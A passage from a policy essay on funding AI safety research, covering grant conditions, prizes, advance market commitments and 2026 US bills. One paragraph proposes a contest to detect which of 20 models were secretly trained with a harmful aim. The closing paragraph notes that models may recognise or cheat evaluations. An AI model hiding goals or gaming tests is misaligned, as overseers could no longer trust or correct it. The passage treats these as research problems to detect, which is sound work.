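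The main drawback is paperwork. Kratsios reported that administrative work already takes up nearly half of researchers' working hours. Requiring a long safety form from every applicant, including those who only use AI to classify images of galaxies, would waste time and lead people to write empty answers.

Governments can also use funding conditions to weaken safety rules. In the Action Plan, the administration proposed restricting AI funding for states whose AI regulations it considers burdensome. A December 2025 executive order asked agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants for the same reason (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If agencies applied this to research, a university in California could lose a grant for safety research because the state had passed an AI safety law.

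Broad funding conditions tend not to outlast the government that wrote them. The Biden administration asked subsidized chip makers to provide benefits such as childcare, and the next administration wanted to remove every requirement it saw as extraneous. A short technical rule with an obvious purpose, like the one on DNA, is more likely to survive a change of government.

### Paying for results

Unlike a grant, a prize pays researchers only if they succeed. Kratsios considers prizes most useful when the goal is clear but nobody knows the best way to reach it. For instance, a private $10 million prize for a crewed flight to the edge of space led competing teams to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The FY2028 memo sets a target of at least three private dollars for each federal dollar in a prize.

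A prize for more capable AI would achieve little, because companies already expect far larger rewards from customers. A safety prize could reward work that the market does not, but success would be hard to define, because a larger model would score better on many existing safety tests.

A better contest would hide the answers. The organisers could train 20 models, toss a coin for each to decide whether to give it a secret harmful aim, and pay the first team that sorts all 20 correctly. A team that guessed would have about a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The organisers could hold back half the prize until the team's method also worked on a newer model, to discourage contestants from designing methods for only one generation of systems.

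Prizes do less than grants to build a field. A small university group cannot pay its students for three years in the hope of winning a prize, and rival teams have a reason to keep partial results secret. Ten million dollars would fund about 17 average NSF grants, which train students whether or not the research succeeds. Kratsios himself considers prizes unsuitable for open-ended, curiosity-driven science.

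In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist. This suits defensive technologies such as ARIA's firewall. A government could promise to install one in its own networks if independent attackers failed to break it within six months. The government would pay nothing if no firewall passed the test, and a company with a good design could borrow against the promise.

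Britain has started to use both tools, though mainly for other purposes. Its autumn 2026 budget includes £15 million for an AI prize that will begin with healthcare and £80 million to buy research from British companies on problems the government needs to solve, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, a technology industry association.

### Research funding in the 2026 bills

Members of Congress have mostly separated research funding from safety rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which covered both, and then divided it among the committees responsible for each subject. The bills on federal research and technology programmes passed the House science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped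 to combine the pieces in time for a vote in December.

The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. According to Hashim and colleagues, that bill and two newer ones, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. These powers apply to companies and don't depend on research grants.

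The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to using public research. According to WLRN, it would ask NIST to develop ways to find and control AI agents and to write guidelines for organisations that use them. NIST's own staff might do much of that work on the agency's small AI budget.

Treating AI regulation and research funding separately could leave a regulator without the science it needs. An official who must decide whether to block a model needs tests that the model cannot recognise or cheat, and researchers have not yet worked out how to build them reliably. Congress could reserve part of the research money in the science bills for such tests, but it would also have to appropriate that money.
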